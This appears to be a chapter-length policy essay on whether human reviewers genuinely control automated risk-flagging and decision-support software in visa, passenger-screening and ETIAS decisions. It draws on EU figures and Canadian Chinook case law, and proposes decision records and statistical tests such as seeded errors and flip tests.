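If reviewers rejected 10% of flags, they would still uphold almost 9,000 flags on innocent people, even if every rejection was correct. Such a low rate is strong evidence of rubber-stamping here, though it might sound like healthy independence.

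Suppose a different tool compares passport numbers with a list of stolen passports. Of the million travellers, 100 carry a listed passport. The tool finds 99 of them and wrongly flags one other person because someone mistyped a number. A perfect reviewer would reject 1% of these flags. A reviewer who rejected 10% would let through at least nine people with stolen passports.

The right override rate also depends on the share of travellers who are wanted. If the first tool screened a million people of whom 10,000 were wanted, it would produce 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, and a perfect reviewer would reject 52% of them. Two airports with the same software and equally good officers could therefore have very different override rates.

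A high override rate isn't proof that reviewers are careful either. In the first example, only about one flag in 112 is correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.1% of the time but would release all 90 wanted people. After weeks of false alarms, reviewers may be more tempted to dismiss every flag than to accept every flag.

An override rate based on flagged cases also leaves out the ten wanted people whom the software missed.

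### The EU's figures for airline passengers

The European Commission has published figures that allow a rough calculation for the EU's passenger information units, whose staff must review every match.

According to the European Commission's 2020 review, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers for further examination in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% of passengers to the police or other competent authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%.

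| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Not passed on | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Implied override rate | 84% | 81% |

The override rate hardly changed, and rounding in the published percentages could account for nearly all of the difference. The workload grew much more because the share of passengers flagged more than doubled, possibly because more countries had their systems running. The deadline for national laws was only May 2018.

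These figures predate the CJEU's 2022 judgment on what human review must involve. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page still referred readers to the 2020 review for evidence of results.

An 81% override rate makes it unlikely that the units as a whole were simply confirming the software's output. But the rate is an EU-wide average, so units in some countries may still have been doing so.

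The Commission goes further and concludes that the system delivers "targeted results" and limits the intrusion on most travellers. The EDPB, a board of the EU's data protection authorities, replied that the Commission's few case studies must be considered against the total amount of processing. This criticism is fair, because a small share of a huge number of passengers can still be many people. A small share also doesn't show whether the units passed the right people on.

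Two hypothetical scenarios could explain the 2019 figures. In the first, 1,100 of the 5,900 flags are correct, and the reviewers pass on exactly those. In the second, only 59 are correct.

| Per million passengers | Correct flags passed on | Wrong flags passed on | Correct flags dropped | Wrong flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate review | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 4,800 |
| Poor review | 53 | 1,047 | 6 | 4,794 |

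Both explanations fit the Commission's percentages. In one, the police receive only people they should examine. In the other, 95% of the people they receive are there by mistake.

It is also unclear what counts as a "correct" flag. When a passenger matches a database record, staff can check whether it's the same person. But with a profile match, a unit could properly pass on someone who turns out to be innocent, because Article 6 of the directive, reproduced by privacy-web.nl, provides for further examination of people who "may be involved" in terrorism or serious crime. A unit may also drop a match that identifies the right person if the suspected offence is not serious enough, so the 4,800 dropped matches should not all be counted as software errors. The authorities should at least publish separate figures for database matches and profile matches.

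### Two rates instead of one

The override rate mixes good corrections with bad ones. Two other rates separate them:

error-catch rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs

wrongful-reversal rate = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs

Return to the 10,089 flags in the invented example, and suppose two reviewers each handle all of them and reject 9,900.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
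| Wrong flags rejected | 9,900 of 9,999 | 9,810 of 9,999 |
| Correct flags rejected | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Override rate | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Error-catch rate | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Wrongful-reversal rate | 0% | 100% |

Anna finds every wanted person and Ben releases every one of them, yet their override rates are identical. The following equation explains why:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × error-catch rate) + (share that are correct × wrongful-reversal rate)

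Correct flags are less than 1% of the total here, so even if reviewers wrongly reversed all of them, the override rate would rise by less than one percentage point. With the stolen-passport tool, only one flag in 100 is wrong, so a reviewer's failure to catch it would barely change the override rate.

An authority needs both rates because either one alone is easy to improve by doing the job badly. A caseworker could get a perfect error-catch rate by rejecting every recommendation, or a perfect wrongful-reversal rate by accepting every one. A target for the override rate has the same flaw. If managers required caseworkers to reject at least 5% of recommendations, they could meet the target by rejecting every twentieth case.

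The override rate can still serve as a warning. If it drops sharply when the queue doubles, while the software and the travellers stay the same, reviewers are probably checking less. If it drops after analysts narrow a bad indicator, the software has probably improved. Comparing officers is fair only when they receive similar cases, and small differences mean little. An officer who rejects 80% of flags in the long run will often reject anywhere from 72% to 88% of a batch of 100.

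Overrides also have to be counted consistently. Suppose caseworkers using a tool like IPIC accept 60 recommendations, reject ten and place 30 on hold. The override rate is 10% of all recommendations or 14% of those decided. If caseworkers later reject many of the held recommendations, both figures are too low. If a supervisor reverses a rejection, it should no longer count as an override, because the software's recommendation was followed in the end.

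Authorities should count repeat flags separately. If 20 travellers each receive the same false flag five times and reviewers clear them every time, the authority records 100 successful overrides. Of these, 80 happened only because nobody acted on the first 20, yet the authority could present all 100 as evidence of careful review.

To calculate the two better rates, an authority must know the right answer in each case, which it doesn't need for the override rate. Staff can often confirm an identity match later from fingerprints or further documents, but they often can't establish whether a risk flag was right, especially after a refusal. An authority can partly solve this problem by giving reviewers test cases whose answers it already knows.

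## Reasons, records and appeal

A refused traveller wants to know what happened in her own case, and she can challenge the refusal only if she can find out. Override rates can't show her this because they describe thousands of cases together.

Suppose a consulate refuses a man a visa because a program misread the balance on his bank statement as €420 when it was €4,200. If nobody tells him that software read the statement, he will assume that an official thought him too poor. If the letter says only "insufficient funds", he will probably send the same statement again. If it gave the figure of €420, he would see the mistake at once. Somebody then has to correct the figure, or his next application will fail in the same way. If the consulate won't correct it, a tribunal needs to see what the officer had on the screen, because €420 is too little for the trip and the refusal would otherwise look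 justified.

An accountable procedure tells people that software took part in the decision, gives them reasons specific to them, keeps a record of the decision, lets them correct their data, and lets them appeal to a body that can examine the basis for the software's output. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to tell people in advance that an automated system will take part in a decision, and to explain afterwards how and why the department reached it. Yet Canada's immigration department had used a program called Chinook for three years before most immigration lawyers heard of it.

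### What Chinook does

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built Chinook in Microsoft Excel and introduced it in 2018. IRCC's *Processing aids* describes it as a display tool. It puts on one screen information that is spread across several slow-loading screens in the main case system. Officers can also prepare their decision in Chinook, with reasons if they refuse, and import both into the main system. IRCC says Chinook lets offices process up to 35% more applications.

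With the same staff, processing 35% more applications cuts the average time per application by about a quarter. Officers have as much time to think as before if the whole reduction comes from screens loading faster, but less if part of it comes from reading less of each application.

Chinook also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to the applicant. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, adds that officers can enter indicators that warn colleagues about a trend, or keywords that identify urgent cases such as weddings. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, but Chinook displays notes from other automated tools, some of which use advanced analytics.

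Mach (2026) reports in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* that most lawyers learned of Chinook in July 2021 from an IRCC director's affidavit. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who has represented several hundred applicants, told Mach that people submit complete applications and receive a generic refusal that "has nothing to do with the evidence". She blames both the technology and pressure on officers to work faster. Karina Juma, who co-founded a monitoring group with her, argues that presenting information in a certain way can amount to a recommendation. The face-matching experiments make that plausible, though they tested explicit verdicts, not spreadsheet layouts. IRCC replies that officers review applications as thoroughly as before.

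### From Ocran to Mehrara

The affidavit came from the case of Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old Ghanaian who wanted to take a business diploma in Calgary at her uncle's expense. An officer in Shanghai refused her a study permit. The notes described the uncle as a strong tie to Canada but his money as coming from a "third party", which Ocran found contradictory.

In *Ocran v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2022), a Federal Court judge upheld the refusal of Ocran's study permit, although he accepted that the officer had not explained why her study plan was unreasonable and had wrongly counted her lack of travel against her. He held that visa officers have only a light duty to give reasons, and he did not consider the errors central. The government also asked him to decide whether the court record was incomplete without Chinook's spreadsheets, which IRCC does not keep. He declined because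 Ocran had not raised the point.

After IRCC refused him a work permit, Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, challenged the use of Chinook, arguing that artificial intelligence had produced the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision with input assembled by software, and that the use of AI was irrelevant to whether the decision was reasonable. The case was a poor test of the complaint about hollow decisions because someone had evidently read the business plan. The officer's notes discussed engineers' salaries, warehouse space and a projected profit of over $540,000 with no evidence of clients.

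Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe two successful cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, the notes were mostly boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge found the reasoning illogical but did not object to boilerplate as such. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered a detailed study plan, and the same judge warned that a tool that gives officers a truncated view may lead to unreasonable decisions.

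The Federal Court examined Chinook most closely in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic and wanted a management degree so that she could start again. The officer who refused her application could not see why a self-employed person would study, and thought her ties to Iran were weak because her son would travel with her, although her husband was staying behind. The court set the refusal aside because the officer had not justified either conclusion.

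The judge rejected Mehrara's arguments about Chinook. He called her estimate of the officer's time untested and kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. He did not need Chinook's spreadsheets because the written reasons were enough to decide the case. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary from Administrative Law Matters, says the ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about such tools.

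But the judge wrote that IRCC's daily deletion of the material its processing technology generates "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an application has risk indicators. Mehrara's application had none, and the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. This helped the government, but the same testimony would be alarming if an application did have a risk indicator.

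### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Ana Karen Juárez López, a Mexican applicant, had little evidence and relied on a time stamp in the main case system, which was the same for the officer's reasons and for the line saying that Chinook had assisted. The Federal Court held in *Juarez Lopez v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025) that this did not show how long the officer had spent on her application. That seems right, because officers write in Chinook and import the result, so the stamp may show only the time of import.

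Her refusal also shows how little a reason needs to contain. The officer wrote that her study plan was inconsistent with her academic and work history, set out no clear career path, and made little sense, given the expense, for someone with a higher level of education. The officer did not mention the fitness course she had chosen or the fitness centre she hoped to open, and the text would fit many graduates who apply for a college diploma. The judge upheld the refusal because her explanation was vague. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), which represented her, argues that the test should be whether a tool influences an officer's reasoning, whatever the tool's technical label.

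A 2026 ruling was stricter about missing reasons. An officer had listed the relevant factors and then declared that a student had not shown how her course would advance her career. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that the judge found these reasons defective and would not let the minister's lawyers supply better ones.

These rulings make bad reasons risky for IRCC, but they do not require it to prove that a person did the reasoning. A plausible stock paragraph could survive review even if the officer had read almost nothing. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how the technology affected their case but often lack the information to do so. If the officer used Chinook, much of that information may be gone by the next day.

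IRCC has at least made the reasons for refusals easier to get. According to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025), IRCC has sent the officer's notes with most temporary-residence refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent-residence refusals since May 2026. It still does not send them with refusals of electronic travel authorisations, Canada's nearest equivalent to ETIAS.

### A model decision record

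A poor record can also hurt the government. In *Vargas Villanueva v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an officer had rejected a student's proof of funds as fraudulent, and the student won in Federal Court partly because nothing in the record justified that finding. In another Federal Court case, the officer's notes contained the phrase "Integrated search noted, 4x", with no explanation in the official record.

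Suppose that ETIAS is running, a risk indicator flags the nurse from Leeds, and Portugal's National Unit refuses her. A good record might look like this, with every detail invented:

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hit on illegal-immigration indicator 14. No other hits | The nurse |
| Version | Third version of the indicator, in force since 2 March | The nurse |
| Data the software used | Age, occupation, city of residence | The nurse |
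| Full definition of the indicator | Ages 30 to 39, health workers, five named cities | Court and inspector |
| Data shown to the officer | Application, travel history, definition of the indicator, share of its past hits that officers cleared (83%) | The nurse, except for the definition |
| Time open | 4 May, 10:02 to 10:11. 12 May, 14:30 to 14:41. Employer's letter open for three minutes | The nurse |
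| Officer's own finding before seeing the output | "Two earlier trips, left on time. Ask for proof of work." Locked at 10:06 | Court and inspector |
| Evidence added | Employer's letter, received 11 May | The nurse |
| Decision and reasons | Refused. "Contract ends 30 June, trip starts 8 August, no later job named. She had a permanent job on both earlier trips." | The nurse |
| Who can be asked | Officer 207 or her supervisor about the decision, the ETIAS Central Unit about the indicator, the Lisbon administrative court about an appeal | The nurse |

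The nurse can answer these reasons. If she has a contract with another hospital from September, she can send it, and the main ground for the refusal disappears. If the notice had said only "illegal immigration risk", she would have had to guess what to send. A reason is not specific enough if it still seems to fit when pasted into a few other applicants' files.

Software can fill in most of the fields in the record, so the officer has to write only her finding and her reasons. The log should show when she opened each document, because a single time stamp on the finished decision proves very little. A log showing that she never opened a letter is strong evidence for an appeal, although opening a document doesn't prove that she read it.

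IRCC describes Chinook's lack of storage as a privacy measure because it avoids creating another database of personal information. But the court in Mehrara's case found that the main system already held everything in the spreadsheets except the officers' working notes, so deleting the spreadsheets does little to protect applicants' privacy.

The judge's better objection to keeping working notes was that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine an officer's passing thoughts. The locked finding in the model record is much narrower than working notes. It is one short entry, made at a fixed point, that lets a court see whether the officer changed her mind after the software's output appeared.

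The authority should keep the record until the appeal deadline passes or, if there is an appeal, until it ends. In *Singh v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court ruled in December 2025 on a work permit that an officer had refused in June 2024. The six months for which the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep automatic logs would have ended a year before that ruling.

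### The right to an explanation

The leading EU ruling on explanations of automated decisions concerns an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but this did little to explain the refusal, since its information suggested that she was creditworthy.

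In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

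In the nurse's case, "our system identified a risk" would fail this test, but "we used your age, occupation and city, and would not have flagged you if you lived in York" would probably pass. The explanation must also describe the rule in force at the time, so the model record includes a version.

An explanation of the method does not show that the data were accurate. The Court pointed to the separate right of access, which lets people check their data and ask for corrections.

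The ruling covers only decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The nurse could rely on it if the flag in practice determined the refusal, as SCHUFA's scores determined loan decisions, but not if the officer made a real decision herself.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further because it covers decisions that an authority takes "on the basis of" the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, even if an official makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the authority for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanation should therefore also cover the officer's part, including what the officer did with the flag.

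The right under Article 86 is subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The postponement to December 2027 and the exemption for systems already in service seem to apply to it too. The system must also count as AI. A person flagged by a simple list match and refused by an officer after a genuine review could therefore fall outside both Article 86 and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. She would still receive the ETIAS refusal notice, but it might not explain the flag.

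### The case for secrecy

Governments argue that explaining a risk indicator teaches people to avoid it. IRCC withholds Chinook's keywords because, it says, releasing those connected with investigative techniques or risk profiles could encourage fraud. *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* (Alota, 2026) reports a similar answer from IRCC, which declined to describe specific techniques.

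This argument is serious where applicants supply a fact themselves and officials can't easily check it. If the nurse learns that her occupation contributed to the hit, the next applicant can write "administrator". The argument is much weaker for age and nationality, which officials can check against the passport. It hardly applies to error rates, since nobody can evade an indicator by knowing that officers clear 83% of its hits. Secrecy also harms the authority, because a bad indicator will last longer if the people it wrongly flags don't know it exists.

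Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance. The GDPR does allow laws that restrict the right of access for security reasons, so border agencies may have more room to refuse. But the same procedure would suit them, since a judge can read an indicator without publishing it.

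In Canada, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) may remove sensitive parts of refusal notes, but an applicant who goes to court can have the court request the complete reasons and check what is missing. IRCC advises applicants to state that they have not received the reasons, so that the court can request them.

When evidence is secret, the judge hears only the government's account of it. In some security cases, the UK and Canada therefore use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence, so they may never learn, for example, that she was in hospital on the day of an alleged meeting. Special advocates would also be too expensive for every disputed travel permit, but an authority could reserve them for refusals based on secret security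 alerts.

An independent inspector can compare hundreds of refusals and find discrimination that a judge reviewing a single file can't see. But an inspector usually can't reverse an individual refusal, so inspection works best alongside court review.

Inspectors may need their access written into border law. Verfassungsblog's *Human Rights and Digital Border Governance* (2025) notes that most data protection regimes exempt processing for national security, and that the AI Act exempts AI used for that purpose and limits transparency for migration and border systems. It warns that such exemptions may hamper regulators. The article also discusses non-binding draft guidance from the UN's human rights office, which would tell states not to use national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits on rights.

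### When several authorities share a refusal

Even with full disclosure, the nurse may struggle to find an authority that can answer for the whole decision. Frontex's Central Unit wrote the indicator, eu-LISA runs the software and Portugal issued the refusal, so each can truthfully say that another controls part of what went wrong.

The CJEU dealt with a similar division in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), where the Netherlands had refused two people visas because other member states objected. The refusing state must identify the state that objected, give the specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons, and name an authority that can explain the remedies available in that state. But the Dutch courts could not examine whether the objection was justified. An applicant may therefore have to bring proceedings in both states to challenge one refusal.

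An ETIAS appeal could have the same weakness. A Portuguese court could overturn the nurse's refusal, but it couldn't strike down an indicator that an EU body wrote, because only the EU's courts can declare an EU body's act invalid. A national judge can refer the question to them.

Knowledge can also be divided within a single department. The evidence in *Mehrara* described another IRCC tool that scans applications for patterns associated with past fraud or other adverse outcomes. It sends a summary to a risk assessment officer, who decides whether to investigate. The front-line officer then receives the results. The evidence also mentioned a firewall and an anti-bias process between this tool and Chinook's risk indicators. An applicant who sees only the front-line officer's notes could hardly judge whether those safeguards worked.

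The deciding state should answer to the traveller for every authority's part in the decision. It could collect explanations from the other authorities within a fixed time, and disregard a risk indicator if its author doesn't reply. If the missing reply concerns a specific security alert, the case should go to a senior official instead. The government, which knows how the work is divided, would then have to find the responsible office, rather than the traveller.

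### Winning after the trip

Ocran's two-year course was due to start in January 2021. The court ruled in February 2022, so even a victory would have come more than a year late. In the 2026 case about the minister's lawyers, the judge sent the application back although it appeared moot, and left the new decision-maker to consider whether there was still anything to decide.

Courts are also getting busier. Canada's Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. Some lawyers partly blame automation, while IRCC denies that technology is the cause. The increase alone doesn't show whether automation contributed, but it makes a quick hearing less likely.

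Most travellers would gain more from a second official's review before the departure date. The nurse receives her refusal on 12 May and is due to travel on 8 August. Those 88 days are plenty of time for an official to read a new employment contract, but far too little for a case like Singh's. To keep the workload manageable, the authority could allow one review request per refusal and require the traveller to provide new evidence or identify a specific error.

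Winning in court after the planned trip can still help an applicant, because an earlier refusal produces a hit on the next ETIAS application. But the applicant may win only a new decision, as Mehrara did when the application went to a different officer. The appeal body should also be able to order the authority to delete a wrongful refusal from the data used in later checks.

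## Testing whether control is real

A traveller's successful appeal exposes one bad decision. An authority has to see how its reviewers handle many cases, including uncontested ones, to find out whether they control the software.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have been trained on automation bias and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the wrong outputs they catch. The checklist takes few resources, but an office could tick every item while its staff approve whatever the software recommends. The test gives better evidence, but it needs people who can run experiments, and its results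 may not apply to another office.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, for instance by running the test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient for border refusals, because an office whose paperwork satisfied the checklist would never have to take the test.

### A specification for one visa service

Suppose a consular service uses software that recommends refusal in 20,000 short-stay visa applications a year. Eight reviewers decide these cases, and a careful review took an average of 20 minutes in trials. The service could turn the five requirements for meaningful control into the following specification, in which all the thresholds are illustrative.

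| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: reviewers can read the whole file | Cases per reviewer per day, and minutes each file stays open | At most 15 cases a day. At most 5% of refusals take under 10 minutes | Ministry inspectors, monthly, from system logs | The service adds staff or narrows the risk indicators within 30 days, and reviews the quick refusals again |
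| Information: reviewers know what the recommendation rests on | Spot questions about sampled files, such as "Which data triggered this?" | 95% correct answers | The data protection officer, every quarter | The screen hides the recommendation until the developer fixes the display |
| Authority: any reviewer can reject a recommendation or request a suspension | Supervisors' reversals, and the time they take to answer suspension requests | No reversal without written reasons. An answer within one working day | Ministry inspectors, twice a year, with confidential interviews | The reviewer's decision stands, and another official takes over the supervisor's role |
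| Override: reviewers catch wrong recommendations, and their decisions take effect | Results on seeded test cases, and the share of overrides that reach the case system | At least 80% of errors caught, even at the low end of the 95% interval. At most 10% of correct recommendations overturned. Every override takes effect the same day | An outside body that holds the answers | The software stops recommending refusals until the office passes a new test |
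| Procedure: each refusal has specific reasons, and a named post answers for it | Auditors try to match each set of reasons to the right file among five similar ones | 90% matched | An outside auditor, yearly | The service reopens the refusals that auditors could not match |

Each threshold is a policy choice about how many people may be harmed by mistakes. If 6,000 of the 20,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, the service still wrongly refuses 1,200 people a year. A minister who had to defend that figure in public might prefer a threshold of 95%.

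The service should publish the thresholds before it runs any test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always justify its approach in hindsight as the best possible. The service also shouldn't average the results across rows, because each of Sterz and colleagues' conditions is necessary for effective oversight.

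*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, has a similar table. It pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator meant to reveal failure. For example, it compares the median review time with the time available, and the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate as not reviewing at all, which is too strict when the operator has seen few outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer who sees 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

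### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a case with a known correct answer, placed among a reviewer's ordinary work. The visa service could run the test in four steps:

1. An outside body takes closed files whose correct answers somebody has established, changes the identifying details and plants one error in each. The software might have misread a bank balance, or matched the applicant with another person's alert.
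2. The body adds files with correct recommendations, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.
3. The case system places both kinds in the normal queue at random times. When a reviewer decides one, the system intercepts the decision before it reaches any database, and then tells her that it was a test.
4. The body counts the errors that reviewers caught and the correct recommendations that they overturned.

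Airports already test baggage screeners in much the same way. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button. The system immediately shows whether the item was inserted, and if it was, she inspects the bag's image again without it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of results from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. It compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected items also found more real ones, so the planted tests were a useful measure of detection. However, screeners caught only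 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. An authority should therefore expect its reviewers to do somewhat worse on real errors than on planted ones.

One likely reason is that some projected images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their airport. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In earlier interviews, screeners had described a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag. A visa file assembled from parts of other files could look fake in the same way, for example if the hotel booking was for a city missing from the itinerary. Changing one fact in a complete real file should work better.

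Tests also become less useful over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years until most screeners were close to the maximum, which made it harder to tell good screeners from weak ones. The researchers could not establish whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

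Planting errors also changes how people work. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people missed more targets when only 2% of images contained one than when half did. Airports use TIP partly to counter this effect. Officers checking a face-matching system that is nearly always right will probably miss errors for the same reason, and planted errors would remind them that errors happen. Part of a good result would then come from the test itself, so an authority that stopped testing after one good year could lose the benefit.

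Regulators disagree about whether to plant errors in live work. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds reviewers misleading data or outputs and checks that they object. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode but would confine it to test environments, because a deliberate error in a working system could cause a real one. That risk is a good reason never to attach a false recommendation to a real applicant's file, but it is a weaker objection to using invented applicants whose files cannot lead to a real decision. The service would have to keep those applicants out of every shared database, or an invented overstay could produce a hit on a real person with the same name.

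### Flip tests

In a flip test, comparable reviewers get the same file with opposite recommendations from the software. Any systematic difference between their decisions comes from the recommendation, because everything else is the same. The face-matching experiment in Maryland used this design.

The visa service could take 200 closed files from another consulate, so that nobody recognises them. It would assign each file at random to two reviewers of similar experience. One would see a recommendation to refuse and the other would see "no concerns". Both would have the same documents and the same time. The service would then subtract one refusal rate from the other:

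pull of the software = refusal rate with a warning − refusal rate with a reassurance

Suppose reviewers refuse 90 of the 200 applicants when they see the warning and 50 when they see the reassurance. The refusal rates are 45% and 25%, so the estimated effect of changing the message is 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 points if the two sets of decisions are treated as independent.

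If the software is often right, its recommendation is evidence, and a sensible reviewer will give it some weight when the file is balanced, so the ideal pull isn't necessarily zero. When the documents clearly support one decision, the recommendation should make almost no difference. The service should therefore sort the files into clear and balanced ones before the test. A pull of 38 points on balanced files and two on clear ones means reviewers are using the software as a tie-breaker, which may be defensible if somebody has shown that the software is accurate. A pull of 20 points on both means they are letting the software outweigh the evidence.

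The service could also repeat the test with the applicant's nationality changed, to see whether reviewers follow warnings more readily for some nationalities than for others.

Reviewers should know that the service runs such tests, though not which files belong to them. No real application should depend on the answers.

### Blind review

A flip test measures how much reviewers' decisions differ between two recommendations, but it cannot show which recommendation influenced them. A blind review provides the missing comparison by giving the same files to reviewers who do not see the system's output.

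Suppose a third group of reviewers gets the 200 files without any recommendation and refuses 60 applicants, or 30%. Compared with this group, the warning raised refusals by 15 percentage points and the reassurance lowered them by five. The 15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-point difference could easily be. On these figures, the service should worry mainly about its warnings.

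Blind review can also show why reviewers do badly on seeded cases. If they reach the right answer in 85% of those cases without the recommendation but only 60% with it, the recommendation is misleading them. If they score 60% either way, the recommendation is probably not the main problem, and the service should look at how much time reviewers have, which documents they can see and how they are trained.

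Regular practice without the software also helps reviewers keep their skills. A reviewer who has never decided a visa application alone has little basis for disagreeing with software that recommends refusal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes scheduling unaided practice for reviewers and measuring how many planted faults they catch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also suggests that reviewers regularly decide a case entirely without the algorithm.

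Some of this testing can happen during ordinary work. If the software withholds its output until the reviewer has locked in her own finding, every case includes a blind review. A separate test is still necessary, because reviewers who know they will soon see the output may put less effort into their first finding.

### Record audits

Seeded, flip and blind tests use artificial situations. Record audits examine what reviewers did with real applicants.

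An auditor first draws a random sample that includes both approvals and refusals. For each case, she reads the application and notes what she would have decided and why before she looks at the reviewer's decision, which could otherwise anchor her own.

She then checks the log to see how long each review took. A single short review means little, since some files are easy. But a group of refusals that took 90 seconds each, or a reviewer who speeds up sharply in the last hour of every shift, needs an explanation.

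The specification then requires auditors to try to match each set of reasons to the right file among five similar ones. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so if auditors succeed only 40% of the time, most of the reasons are too general for an applicant to answer. Software can help by finding sentences that recur in hundreds of refusals, although a standard phrase may be adequate when the reason is a missing passport.

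Finally, the auditor tracks later outcomes, such as successful appeals, new applications that another officer approved on the same facts, and overstays by people whom reviewers cleared. Each provides only partial evidence. For example, few refused applicants appeal, and those who do may have had stronger cases.

An outside regulator can treat missing records as a finding. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) urged the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, to draw up a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its automated selection tools. In its response, the Belastingdienst summarises the AP's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. An authority should have to produce evidence of review, and should not get the benefit of the doubt if it cannot.

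### How many cases are enough

A test on a sample gives only an estimate of how reviewers perform in general. If p is the share of errors they caught and n is the number of seeded errors, a simple approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 errors, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, gives an interval of about 71% to 87%, so the office's true catch rate could plausibly be well below 80%.

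| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Testing four times as many cases makes the interval about half as wide. The visa service's specification requires the low end of the interval to be at least 80%, so none of these results would pass. To pass, reviewers would need to catch at least 88 of 100 errors, or 336 of 400. This rule gives the service a reason to run a large test. If the rule used the raw percentage instead, a small office could pass by luck.

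Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the miss rate. If reviewers catch all 300 seeded errors, their miss rate is probably below about 1%, because at exactly 1% the chance of 300 catches in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit, so after only 30 cases without a miss, the rate could still be about 10%. The result also applies only to errors like the seeded ones, so reviewers who catch every misread bank balance may still miss a discriminatory indicator.

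These intervals assume that each case is an independent trial, which is not quite true when the same eight people handle all of them. An 80% average could come from six reviewers who catch 95% of errors and two who catch 35%. An applicant's protection would then depend heavily on who reviews her file, so the service should report the spread between reviewers along with the average.

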